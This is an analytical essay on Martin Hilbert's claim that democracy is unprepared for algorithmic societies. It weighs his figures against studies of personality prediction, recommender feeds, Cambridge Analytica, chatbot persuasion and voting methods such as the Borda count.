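# Martin Hilbert's argument that democracy is unprepared for algorithmic societies

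## What does Hilbert mean when he says democracy is unprepared?

Martin Hilbert (born 1977) is a German-born social scientist and professor of communication at the University of California, Davis. He argues that algorithms (procedures that turn data into decisions) now predict and influence people so well that democratic institutions no longer work as their designers intended. He has made this argument since 2017, mostly in Spanish-language interviews, and his wording has changed a good deal.

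### A career spent measuring information

Hilbert first became known for a 2011 estimate, published with Priscila López, of how much information all the world's devices could store, transmit and compute. They dated the start of the digital age to 2002, the first year humanity could store more information in digital than in analogue form. Digital formats held less than 1 percent of stored information in the late 1980s and 99 percent by 2012. Storage and communication capacity grew by 25 to 35 percent a year over those decades, and computing capacity by about 80 percent. In *La etapa de evolución social en la que nos encontramos ya está*, an interview with Santillán Vásquez (2018) for the Peruvian journal *Contratexto*, Hilbert concludes that brains cannot keep up and that people must "fight fire with fire" by letting software extract the patterns.

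Hilbert has a large audience in Latin America because he made much of his career there. For fifteen years he was an economic affairs officer at the United Nations, where he created and ran the Information Society programme at its regional commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. He advised presidents, legislators and companies in more than 20 countries, according to the Library of Congress' *Kluge Center Hosts Conversation on Big Data and Its Impact on Democracy* (2018), a press release for a talk he gave there as a visiting scholar. He lived in Chile for eleven years, and a reporter for the Chilean newspaper La Tercera called his Spanish perfect.

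### The argument in five steps

Hilbert's fullest written statement is his essay *La democracia en la encrucijada digital* ("Democracy at the digital crossroads"), which dates from 2018 or later. He does not number his steps there, but together with the interviews it yields this argument:

1. Digital footprints let algorithms predict people. A digital footprint is the data a person leaves by using phones, websites and apps. Hilbert told Santillán Vásquez that social scientists used to publish results that explained 20 percent of the variance in behavior, and that with big data they can make predictions of 80 or 90 percent. This is an empirical claim. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since the share of variation a theory explains and the share of guesses that come out right are different measures. Anyone who guesses that a person will be at home at three in the morning will usually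 be right.

2. Whoever holds the predictions can exploit people's weaknesses. Social scientists call the underlying situation an information asymmetry: a platform or campaign knows much more about the citizen than the citizen knows about it. In La Nación's *Martin Hilbert*, a June 2021 interview in the Argentine newspaper, he said that people had worried about machines overtaking human strengths, when a machine only has to master lust, narcissism, anger and envy. The law forbids teachers, lawyers, psychologists, doctors and priests to profit from the weaknesses of those in their care. Facebook and Google, he says, do exactly that. Whether the exploitation works is an empirical matter. That it wrongs people is a value judgment, and the comparison with the professions is his argument for it.

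3. Democracy depends on citizens who form and express a will of their own. Hilbert writes that surveillance, the manipulation of opinion and the hidden shifting of preferences conflict with the principles of representative democracy, in which citizens elect a small group to deliberate and decide for them. This step is about values. No measurement could refute it, though someone with a more modest idea of what democracy is for could reject it.

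4. Democratic institutions date from an age of slow information. When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, Hilbert writes, Californians waited five days for the Pony Express to bring the news. Information now travels at the speed of light, and the institutions have hardly changed. That is a historical claim, and so an empirical one.

5. They must therefore be rebuilt. The essay calls for new constitutions. To Santillán Vásquez he said that democracy needs complete reinvention and, when he came to the question of how, that he did not have the answer. This is a recommendation. It needs the facts in steps 1, 2 and 4, the value in step 3, and a further assumption that a redesign would do better than repairs.

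This list contains two complaints, that somebody is tampering with the citizen's will and that the channel carrying that will to the government is antiquated. Fixing the second problem would not fix the first, because a faster channel would carry a manipulated will just as faithfully as a free one. Hilbert joins them by describing democracy as, in essence, a problem of information processing, so that a corrupted input and an outdated channel are both faults in a single system.

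The complaint about speed is the weaker of the two. The telegraph reached California in 1861, a year after Lincoln's election, and representative government spread across much of the world in the age of telegraph, radio and television. If something has gone wrong since, the cause is more likely to be the power to address each voter separately (steps 1 and 2). Hilbert made that link himself in 2018 when he described microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on what data suggest about them. He told Santillán Vásquez that a politician can send 200,000 versions of one message, each fitted to somebody's fears, and can adjust a speech to the reactions on Twitter while giving it. Meanwhile, voters watch their representatives too closely to let them deliberate, and Hilbert called the result populism.

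Hilbert calls democracy "unprepared" mainly because nobody has built the right technology or adjusted the institutions. He does not blame digital technology as such. Most investment in machine learning, software that uses patterns in data to reach a set goal, has gone into marketing and national security, and he sees no reason to expect tools made for those purposes to serve public debate as well. He thinks the same methods could support a democracy "more democratic" than any in history. In an extreme version, a neural network (a machine-learning model that transforms information through many successive layers) would take over much of what Congress does.

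In the Library of Congress' *Can Big Data Save Us from Ourselves?* (2018), a three-way written conversation, Hilbert said that "institutions are social algorithms", which makes rewriting them sound feasible. Andrew Meade McGee, a historian of computing, replied that people place their hopes in technologies but build checks and balances into institutions because they know institutions are imperfect, and that an ordinary citizen can challenge a legislator more easily than a machine. Americans had placed similar hopes in technical methods before. Progressive reformers around 1900 trusted the new statistics to fix industrial society, and their efforts led to both better public health and eugenics. At the end of the 1960s, a group of science advisers proposed a fourth branch of government that would run on mainframe computers.

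Hilbert agreed that people expect too much of technology, and asked why algorithms should not have checks and appeals as well. He said algorithms need not be perfect, only better than institutions that have produced inequality and environmental destruction. This is a fair reply on checks and balances, but it is weaker against the historical point that reformers have declared the old institutions inadequate at least twice before, and the institutions survived both times.

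### From elections to AI in general

Hilbert first made the argument about political campaigns. On 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, the Chilean magazine The Clinic published Daniel Hopenhayn's interview with him under a headline saying that Obama and Trump had used big data to brainwash people. The interview won Hopenhayn a Chilean journalism prize. The same year, BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, ran a headline saying that democracy is not prepared for the digital era and is being destroyed. Hilbert looked prescient when the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its use of Facebook data broke in 2018. Hopenhayn interviewed him again in *Martin Hilbert y el escándalo de Facebook*, where Hilbert said, "We are attacking the symptoms, but not the disease."

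In 2018, Hilbert was worried about democracy in particular. He told Santillán Vásquez that the economy, health care, education and culture would all evolve, but that democracy would not. He was even confident that societies would work out who may see whose medical data.

By 2021 Hilbert's focus had shifted from a candidate's campaign advertising to the everyday feed. His main example in La Nación was YouTube's recommender algorithm, which chooses what each user sees next, usually to increase the time spent watching. People come for one video and end up watching for hours. His political example was the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which he traced to a conspiracy theory.

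Hilbert's interview with La Tercera in January 2024 is broader and gloomier. He recalled that some twenty years earlier, over beer in Santiago, he and his colleagues had agreed on three rules for any future AI. Nobody should connect it to the public internet, let it learn to program itself, or give it to children or untrained people. He said companies had since broken all three. Microsoft had connected ChatGPT's technology to its search engine, ChatGPT wrote better code than his students, and Snapchat had given a chatbot to its young users. "We put our foot in it", he said. For 25 years he had expected there would be a time to prepare, but that time had passed. He described social media as humanity's first encounter with AI, said it had already done harm, and thought people were "not even close" to ready for the second.

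Hilbert meant that the chance to set the rules before the technology arrived had passed, but he thought some measures could still help. In the same interview he praised a Chilean law on "neurorights" as a start and called for algorithmic audits, in which outsiders feed a system inputs and record what it returns.

Hilbert's later work continues the drift, with much less about elections than in 2017. His March 2024 lecture slides, *Ethical Policy-Making in an AI-Driven World*, open with the growth in the size of AI models and with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In 2025 he warned that people who ignore AI could lose their jobs, and published research on what social media algorithms can learn about children and at-risk teenagers. He has since taught a course on AI agents and described AI as the social fabric in which people live. The change has made his thesis harder to test, because he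 originally named a technique and the people who used it, while his statement to La Tercera that "artificial intelligence already governs the world" could fit almost any outcome.

### Matter, energy, information, knowledge

Hilbert's interviews draw on a theory of history in which societies first learned to transform matter, in the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages. They then learned to transform energy, with water power, steam, electricity and the combustion engine, and in a third stage, information. Now they are transforming knowledge, which he sometimes counts as the second half of the third stage and sometimes, as in La Nación, as a fourth.

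Hilbert takes the framework from innovation theory. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described waves of expansion and slump, each lasting several decades, and Joseph Schumpeter explained them by "creative destruction", in which a new technology ruins old ways of producing as it creates new ones. Carlota Perez, a later economist in this line, added the political part. She argues that competition forces firms to adopt a new technology quickly, while routine, ideology and vested interests slow other institutions down, and that this difference in pace causes a turbulent period. Her account is the best available explanation for Hilbert's remark that the economy would adapt and democracy would not. But she finds the same lag in every wave, so her account gives a reason to expect trouble without showing that this wave will end representative government, which steam and electricity did not.

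Schumpeter's work is also awkward support for step 3. In the 1940s he argued that the popular will is largely manufactured, and he defined democracy more modestly, as a competition among leaders for votes. On that view, manipulation is nothing new and does not by itself make a system undemocratic.

Hilbert calls the present stage *algoritmización*, or "algorithmification". He told La Tercera that it is to knowledge what digitalization is to information. Digitalization turned text, sound and pictures into bits, the unit of information. Algorithmification automates the next step, turning information into knowledge of what to do. People used to start with data and work out a procedure that would reach their goal. With machine learning, they supply the data and the goal, and the machine finds the procedure. For example, they enter their location and Rome as their destination, and the software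 picks the route.

He believes that this has already gone too far to undo. In 2018 he told Santillán Vásquez that AI made 80 percent of the decisions on the stock exchange and 99.9 percent of those about distributing electricity, and that online matching produced more than half of American marriages. He said that an observer who found such a species would treat it and its machines as one. These figures should be treated with caution, because by 2020 Hilbert himself was citing only three in four stock market transactions and one in three marriages that began online. A website that introduces a couple also doesn't decide that they will marry. Software that balances a power grid pursues a goal that engineers gave it, and by Hilbert's own account of machine learning, setting goals is still up to people. He worries most about who sets them. In the conversation published by the Library of Congress,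 he said that his biggest fear was a worldwide "algorithmic institutional structure" in which commercial interests come first.

### What he means by existential risk

Hilbert told La Nación in 2021 that "we run the risk that humanity will cease to exist", and he ranked the danger with global warming and the pandemic. He meant that people would survive but no longer think for themselves. He asked "Who is in charge of our minds?" and said explicitly that he did not mean Terminators, or people fighting for their lives. Philosophers usually keep the term existential risk for human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Hilbert knows that literature, and in 2018 he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and allowed that a future of Terminators deserved some concern.

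As evidence, Hilbert said that false news once made up about 10 percent of YouTube's recommendations, and about 5 percent after Google acted in 2019. The interviewer calculated that someone who spends an hour a day on the site would see three minutes of conspiracy theories. Hilbert agreed and added that two billion people watch YouTube, about as many as there are Christians. The calculation assumes that everyone watches for an hour a day and follows the recommendations in exact proportion, so it conveys little beyond scale. Exposure also doesn't show that viewers are controlled, since people hear sermons and see advertisements without losing control of their minds.

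Hilbert suggests that people are in charge as long as they can pause between a stimulus and their response. He cites a saying, which he credits to the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, that the freedom to choose lies in the space between the two. This is why he recommends meditation as well as regulation. If software works out how to reach a goal, as in his 2024 account of machine learning, the main task left to people is choosing the goal. He told La Tercera that they need calm and wisdom to do it. People who only react to whatever a feed shows them would be giving up that task too.

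## Do algorithms know people better than they know themselves, and can they steer votes?

Hilbert's claims about prediction and influence are easy to confuse. People could be predictable without being easy to influence.

### What Facebook likes reveal

In 2021 Hilbert told La Nación that ten Facebook likes are enough for artificial intelligence to know you better than your colleagues do. With 100 likes, he said, it knows you better than your family does, with 150 better than your partner and your mother do, and with 200 better than you know yourself. The figures appear to come from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015).

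The three psychologists worked with 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-question personality test measuring openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A statistical model learned from some of the volunteers which likes went with which scores, then predicted the scores of others. Facebook friends also judged many of the volunteers, using a ten-question version of the test. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the judgments with the volunteers' own answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.56 for the model and 0.49 for the friends.

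| Whom the computer outdoes | Hilbert in La Nación | Youyou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A work colleague | 10 likes | 10 likes |
| A friend or housemate | no figure | 70 likes |
| A family member | 100 likes (mother: 150) | 150 likes |
| A partner | 150 likes | 300 likes |
| Oneself | 200 likes | no figure |

Hilbert correctly states how many likes an algorithm needs to know someone better than a colleague does, but he gives only half the number it needs to outdo a partner. The average user had 227 likes, according to a University of Cambridge press release, which is enough for the algorithm to outdo a parent but not a spouse.

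The computer's lead over friends is also small. Its correlation of 0.56 accounts for 31 percent of the differences between people (0.56 squared), and the friends' correlation of 0.49 accounts for 24 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, the computer would correctly pick which of two random volunteers scores higher on a trait about 69 times in 100, compared with about 66 for a friend and 50 for random guessing.

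The study could not have shown that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, because it used their own answers as the standard of truth. Hilbert's last figure may come from a looser remark in *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016), where the journalists Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus wrote that with more likes the model could even surpass what people thought they knew about themselves. The remark has some basis, because Youyou and colleagues also used the personality scores to predict things like substance use and physical health, and for some of these the score from likes did better than the score from the questionnaire. But that only compares two ways of scoring personality, not the model's predictions with what people already know about themselves, such as whether they drink.

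Hilbert also told La Nación that Facebook can predict sexual orientation with more than 90 percent precision. The best-known study, which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published in 2013, reported 88 percent for men and 75 percent for women. These figures measure, in effect, how often the model could tell which of two people was gay when one was gay and the other straight. Picking gay men out of a whole population is much harder, because straight men so outnumber them that many of the men flagged would be straight. The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that the study's predictions of personality were weaker, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43. It reports similar correlations for phone-call records, which is far from Hilbert's claim that the way people open and close windows on their phones predicts personality "in more than 80%".

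### How predictable is behavior?

Hilbert claimed more broadly that behavior is now 80 to 90 percent predictable. In the abstract of a 2018 talk for TICAL, a Latin American technology conference, he concluded from this that the study of society was becoming "a science of truth". The same year he told Santillán Vásquez that he could use a phone's traces to predict, with 90 percent probability, where its owner would be in two years.

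The claim about location probably goes back to Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*. They took three months of phone records from 50,000 people and asked how often the best possible algorithm could guess the next location. They first calculated the entropy of each person's movements, which is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next place once the earlier places are known. They then solved this equation for p, the highest possible share of correct guesses:

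S = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

Here S is the entropy, N is the number of places the person visits, and H(p) is the uncertainty about whether a given guess will be right. The typical entropy was 0.8 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice between fewer than two equally likely places, and p was 93 percent. This is an upper limit on accuracy, and no actual algorithm had reached it. Guessing the place where someone usually is at that hour of the week was right about 70 percent of the time. Adam Sadilek and John Krumm later extracted each person's typical days from GPS traces and used them to forecast locations more than a year ahead. This makes Hilbert's two-year claim plausible for people whose routine stays the same.

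Forecasts of how people's lives turn out have been much less accurate. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of variables on more than 4,000 American families and asked them to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variance in two of the outcomes and about 5 percent in the other four, little better than a simple formula with four variables. So on the measure Hilbert applied to the old social science, machine learning scored no better. The data came from surveys rather than phones, and digital footprints might have helped, but these results show no jump to 80 or 90 percent.

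Language models have made it much easier to infer people's traits from their posts, because they don't first have to learn from thousands of completed questionnaires. Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge personality from Facebook posts, and the judgments correlated with self-ratings at only about 0.29. Late in 2024, Park and colleagues ran as direct a test as anyone has of whether a model can know people better than they know themselves. They gave a model two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer a long social survey as each of them would. The model matched 69 percent of their answers, while the people themselves matched 81 percent when they retook the survey two weeks later.

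A larger test in 2025 had weaker results. Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of survey participants from extensive personal data. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the participants' own. Detailed personal data helped the models tell people apart but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answer. Newer models have since overtaken those in all these tests and may well do better, so the results are stronger evidence against Hilbert's claims from 2018 and 2021 than against any he might make in future.

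### How a recommender finds a weakness

An algorithm may not need to know a person completely to influence them. In discussing how machines master lust and envy, Hilbert argues that they only have to surpass people at their worst. He told La Nación that YouTube's algorithm learns more about viewers the longer they watch, until the brain has no chance of resisting.

Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, described in 2016 how the system worked. One neural network narrowed millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and a second ranked those by expected viewing time. The second network learned from past behavior, with each clicked video weighted by the minutes watched. The engineers retrained the system on newer data, so long sessions did give it more to learn from, as Hilbert says.

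This procedure does not distinguish envy from curiosity. It exploits a weakness only when doing so keeps people watching longer than something better would, and some evidence suggests that this happens. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025) describes an audit in which automated accounts showed a preference for content with a particular emotion. Compared with control accounts, YouTube's recommendations reinforced the negative emotions. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favored angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose. Hilbert's main complaint is about this gap between what people click on and what they want.

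The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raises a different objection. She is answering the technology industry rather than Hilbert, though he repeats many of the industry's claims. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), she argues that software can record clicks and time spent but cannot observe preferences. Clicks and time are only proxies (measurable stand-ins), and no proxy is identical to what it stands for. The people who pay for recommendations want sales or advertising revenue, so the algorithm favors lucrative preferences and helps to produce the preferences it is supposed to find. She compares the industry's promises with the "motivational research" that Vance Packard described in 1957, whose practitioners mainly persuaded advertisers to buy dubious psychology.

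Hildebrandt's argument weakens Hilbert's claim about knowledge and strengthens his claim about influence. If a site shows someone gambling videos for a year and then correctly predicts that he will watch another, it is partly predicting its own effect. The site has therefore learned less about him, and influenced him more, than its accuracy suggests. Hildebrandt adds that anyone who asks her for "the data that proves my point" has misunderstood it. That is reasonable for her point about proxies, which is conceptual, but only measurement can settle how much feeds change people.

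### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica tried to sell Hilbert's mechanism to political campaigns. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, put a personality quiz on Facebook and paid people to take it. *Your likes, your vote?* (Suárez-Gonzalo, 2018) reports that almost 300,000 did. Facebook also let the app collect data about their friends, which brought the total to about 87 million profiles. Cambridge Analytica got the data through Kogan and could use the quiz answers to train a model like Youyou's, then apply it to everyone else. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it had profiled all 220 million American adults. To show how campaigns could use the profiles, he presented two advertisements for gun rights, reproduced in *Cambridge Analytica exposed*. The one for anxious voters showed a burglar's hand smashing a window, and the one for voters who cared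 about tradition showed a man and a child out hunting.

After a three-year investigation, the UK Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, reported in October 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available software, and had probably exaggerated how much data it held. Its models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's own staff doubted them. The commissioner also found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond early inquiries. In March 2017, the New York Times had reported that company executives admitted never using psychological profiles in the Trump campaign.

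Hilbert's figure of 200,000 versions of one political message looks inflated, like others from this affair. Grassegger and Krogerus reported that Trump's team tested 175,000 variations of its advertisements on the day of the third presidential debate. Most differed only in details such as the heading, color or caption. The campaign was measuring which version got the best response, and that requires no psychological insight into voters.

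Microtargeting by personality can work in advertising. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed more than three million Facebook users advertisements that matched or mismatched their likely personality, and matching raised purchases by up to 50 percent. But only 390 people bought anything in their campaign for a beauty product, and critics pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than random assignment, determined who saw which version. Changing a vote is harder. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its persuasive effect was zero. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 presidential election, so even a tiny effect could have mattered, but so could almost any other influence on voters that year.

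Suárez-Gonzalo thinks that asking whether the company swung the election distracts from the business model that made the attempt possible. Hilbert similarly remarked that people were attacking the symptoms and not the disease. His argument is also stronger when it focuses on the business model, because collecting 87 million profiles without consent was wrong even if nobody changed their vote.

La Nación credits Hilbert with warning about Cambridge Analytica a year before the scandal. His interview with The Clinic did appear fourteen months before the whistleblower Christopher Wylie went public in March 2018. But The Guardian had already reported on the company's use of Facebook data in December 2015. In November 2016 the London School of Economics published a blog post about the company's covert gathering of likes, and Grassegger and Krogerus published their investigation that December. Hilbert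 brought the story to a large new audience and drew a broader conclusion from it.

### Experiments on feeds

In his essay on democracy at the digital crossroads, Hilbert writes that researchers have repeatedly shown that digital manipulation influences elections and intensifies polarization. On polarization, he cites the Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015). They measured how much news that opposed their views reached users, not how polarized the users became, and found that people's own choices limited that exposure more than the algorithm did.

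Hilbert has better evidence from an experiment he helped to run. In *Do Search Algorithms Endanger Democracy?*, Cho, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) manipulated the search and viewing history available to YouTube's algorithm, then showed people in a laboratory the political videos it recommended. Videos chosen using participants' own searches increased affective polarization (dislike of the other political side) and aligned participants' feelings about politics more closely with their ideology. This supports Hilbert's view that a feed can harden people in opinions they already hold. But a laboratory experiment provides little evidence about whether the effect lasts, and people can come to dislike the other side more without changing their vote.

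Larger studies have mostly failed to find the same effect on YouTube. According to Princeton University, Brandon Stewart, Andy Guess and colleagues built a site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations on gun control and the minimum wage. They detected no polarizing effect in the short term. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had some bots copy the viewing of real users while others followed only the recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than those that copied users. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate content, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting its old preference within about 30 videos. This is a problem for Hilbert's picture of a machine that learns and retains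 what people are really like, at least for YouTube since it changed its algorithm in 2019.

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as Hilbert would expect, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed after three months.

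The results from X, formerly Twitter, support Hilbert's argument more. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 participants felt colder toward the other party when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer. The difference was about two points on a 100-point scale. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, American attitudes usually take about three years to change that much.

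*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what Hilbert has in mind. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize the issues Republicans stress, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had begun to follow. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

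So a feed can shift political opinions, and the shift can last after people stop using the feed. But X's algorithm moved people in one direction by promoting conservative posts and demoting traditional news media. An owner who wanted that result would need to control what millions of people see, but wouldn't need to know any user's secret weakness. This danger is more like that of a dominant newspaper or broadcaster than the one Hilbert describes, and it is no less serious for democracy.

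### Experiments on chatbots

Experiments with chatbots provide even clearer evidence against the power of personal targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point to its effect on their opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims and also tended to get more facts wrong. Hilbert is right that machines can change minds, but in these experiments they did so by presenting a lot of information, some of it false, and personal knowledge of the listener contributed very little.

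Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this on actual elections. Before the 2024 US vote, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. The models were less persuasive when told not to use facts and evidence. These effects are large by the standards of campaign advertising, and they support Hilbert's fear of automated persuasion better than anything known about Cambridge Analytica does. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to talk to a chatbot.

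## Why does he think parliaments are out of date, and could software do their work?

The other half of Hilbert's complaint is that governments learn very little from elections about what voters want, even when no feed has influenced those voters. He makes this case most fully in his essay on democracy at the digital crossroads, published in *Computación y democracia* (2019), an issue of the University of Chile's computer science magazine, Revista Bits de Ciencia.

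### The trade-off between size and depth

Hilbert treats democracy as a problem of processing information. A government has to find out what millions of people want and turn it into law, but nobody can listen to all of them at length. Hilbert writes that every democracy therefore has to limit either how many people take part or how much they can say. In a representative democracy, a small group debates in depth on behalf of everyone else. In a direct democracy, everyone takes part but can only answer a question that somebody else has written. He had described this trade-off between group size and depth of argument ten years earlier in *The Maturing Concept of E-Democracy* (2009), where he hoped that software like Wikipedia's, which lets millions of people write something together, could overcome it.

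Hilbert does not want a return to direct democracy. He told Santillán Vásquez that politicians should represent a voter's reasoning, not her opinion. She picks someone who would reach the conclusion she would reach if she had time to study the question. Politicians who follow online reactions minute by minute act on the public's instructions instead. In his 2007 book *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, Hilbert warned that constant digital feedback would bind representatives to such instructions and favor populists.

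The modern vote, he writes in the essay, carries almost exactly one bit of information, left or right, which he calls an embarrassingly small bandwidth. For a choice between two options, one bit is in fact the maximum. If a voter will choose the left with probability p, her vote carries this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A vote between left and right carries 1 bit of information when both are equally likely. In a district where nine in ten people vote left, it carries only 0.47 bits, because anyone could have guessed most of the votes in advance. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so a ranking carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, makes a similar complaint, which he developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. He argues that people have had to reduce complex wishes to a handful of options,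 and that AI could remove the need.

However, a message can carry few bits and still be powerful, because bits measure only how much uncertainty it removes. Voters can dismiss a government with a single bit, and that bit is worth more to them than a thousand bits of comments that the government can ignore.

### Richer ballots

Hilbert's simplest remedy is to ask voters for more information about their preferences. He mentions voting-advice apps, which ask users 20 to 50 questions and compare their answers with party programs. He also recommends the method of Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate earns points based on their position in each voter's ranking.

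Suppose 100 voters rank four candidates. 51 of them rank the candidates A, C, D, B, and the other 49 rank them B, C, D, A. A first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last 0. If D drops out, the points become 2, 1 and 0.

| Candidate | Points with D on the ballot | Points without D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 153 | 102 |
| B | 147 | 98 |
| C | 200 | 100 |
| D | 100 | (not standing) |

With all four candidates, C wins easily although nobody puts C first, which is what Hilbert likes about the method. A runoff between A and B would give 51 people their favorite and 49 people their last choice, while C is acceptable to all of them. He complains that runoffs reward a faction with 50.1 percent and punish one with 49.9 percent, even though a consensus candidate may be available.

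But C wins only because D is on the ballot. Every voter prefers C to D, so D has no hope of winning, yet without D, A beats C by 102 points to 100, even though no voter has changed her mind about A or C. A party that wanted C to win would therefore have a reason to persuade D to stand. A's supporters could respond by pretending to prefer D to C, which would give A 153 points, D 151 and C 149. Hilbert names Borda together with the Marquis de Condorcet, another mathematician of the time, but Condorcet's method of comparing candidates in pairs would elect A, who beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49.

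The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing any single voter from dictating the result, and ordering any two options without regard to a third. Borda's method fails the last condition.

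Hilbert accepts the theorem. He takes it to mean that there isn't always an outcome that satisfies everyone, and replies that there is often one that satisfies most people. That is true, but somebody still has to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up, and no amount of data about voters' preferences can settle that. Software that combined opinions would have the decision built in.

### The health-care experiment

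Hilbert tried out a richer ballot on 126 students. His team asked them about eight issues on which "Obamacare", the American health-care law of 2010, differed from the Republican alternative, "Trumpcare". The researchers weighted the answers by rank and ran a principal component analysis, which looks for answers that vary together. The four resulting components explained 63 percent of the variance. Two issues dominated each component, and in every case students who leaned toward Obamacare on one leaned toward Trumpcare on the other.

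The team then invented four candidates whose priorities matched the components and asked the students to rank them. Two weeks after the first survey, 89 percent of the students took part again. The most popular candidate supported Obamacare on women's health and Trumpcare on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The same pattern appeared when the students repeated the original survey. Hilbert thinks this suggests a possible deal that would keep Obamacare's provisions on women's health and offer Republicans their version of Medicaid.

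The study illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for the deal. The second round shows that these students' answers were stable, but not that other Americans share them. All four candidates came from the analysis, so students who wanted a straight party line apparently had nobody to choose. Four components out of eight would explain half the variance even if the eight answers were unrelated, and somewhat more in a small sample, so the 63 percent explained here indicates only a modest pattern. The burden of the deal would also fall on people with low incomes, and a group of university students can hardly speak for them.

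The ranking may also have produced some of the opposition. Hilbert does not explain how the weights worked. If each student ranked the eight issues against one another, moving one issue up meant moving another down. Every component would then set some issues against others, even if the students had answered at random. The effect would be weaker if the scores also had a plus or minus sign for the preferred party's option. In either case, the ranking method would not explain why women's health and Medicaid in particular ended up opposed.

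There is better evidence that people's preferences cross party lines. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from 267 volunteers who, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, chose between pairs of proposals from the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. He trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77 percent of the time and three others about 70 percent. The models mostly did better than a rule that assumed left-wingers always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives Bolsonaro's. Even when both proposals came from the same candidate, so party was no guide, the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time.

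This supports Hilbert's view that a vote for a party hides a lot of what people want. It is less encouraging for letting a model vote for an individual, because even the best model got nearly a quarter of the choices wrong, and all the models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a degree. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. They were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of only 5 percent of the volunteers explained about 30 percent of the variation in the proposals' overall popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75 percent.

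### A neural network in place of Congress

Hilbert's more ambitious idea is to drop fixed options. A government planning an education reform would ask all citizens to write down what matters to them. He told Santillán Vásquez that in Peru this would mean 30 million answers. An AI would search the answers for patterns, and officials would use these to design policy, with no need for a vote.

Hilbert compares a legislature to a deep neural network. Representative democracy passes raw opinions through layers of districts, parties and committees to produce something usable, much as the network passes data through layers that make it usable while keeping as much information as possible. James Madison wrote in 1787 that representatives would "refine and enlarge" the public's views by passing them through a chosen body of citizens. In Hilbert's "extreme version", a neural network would replace that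 body.

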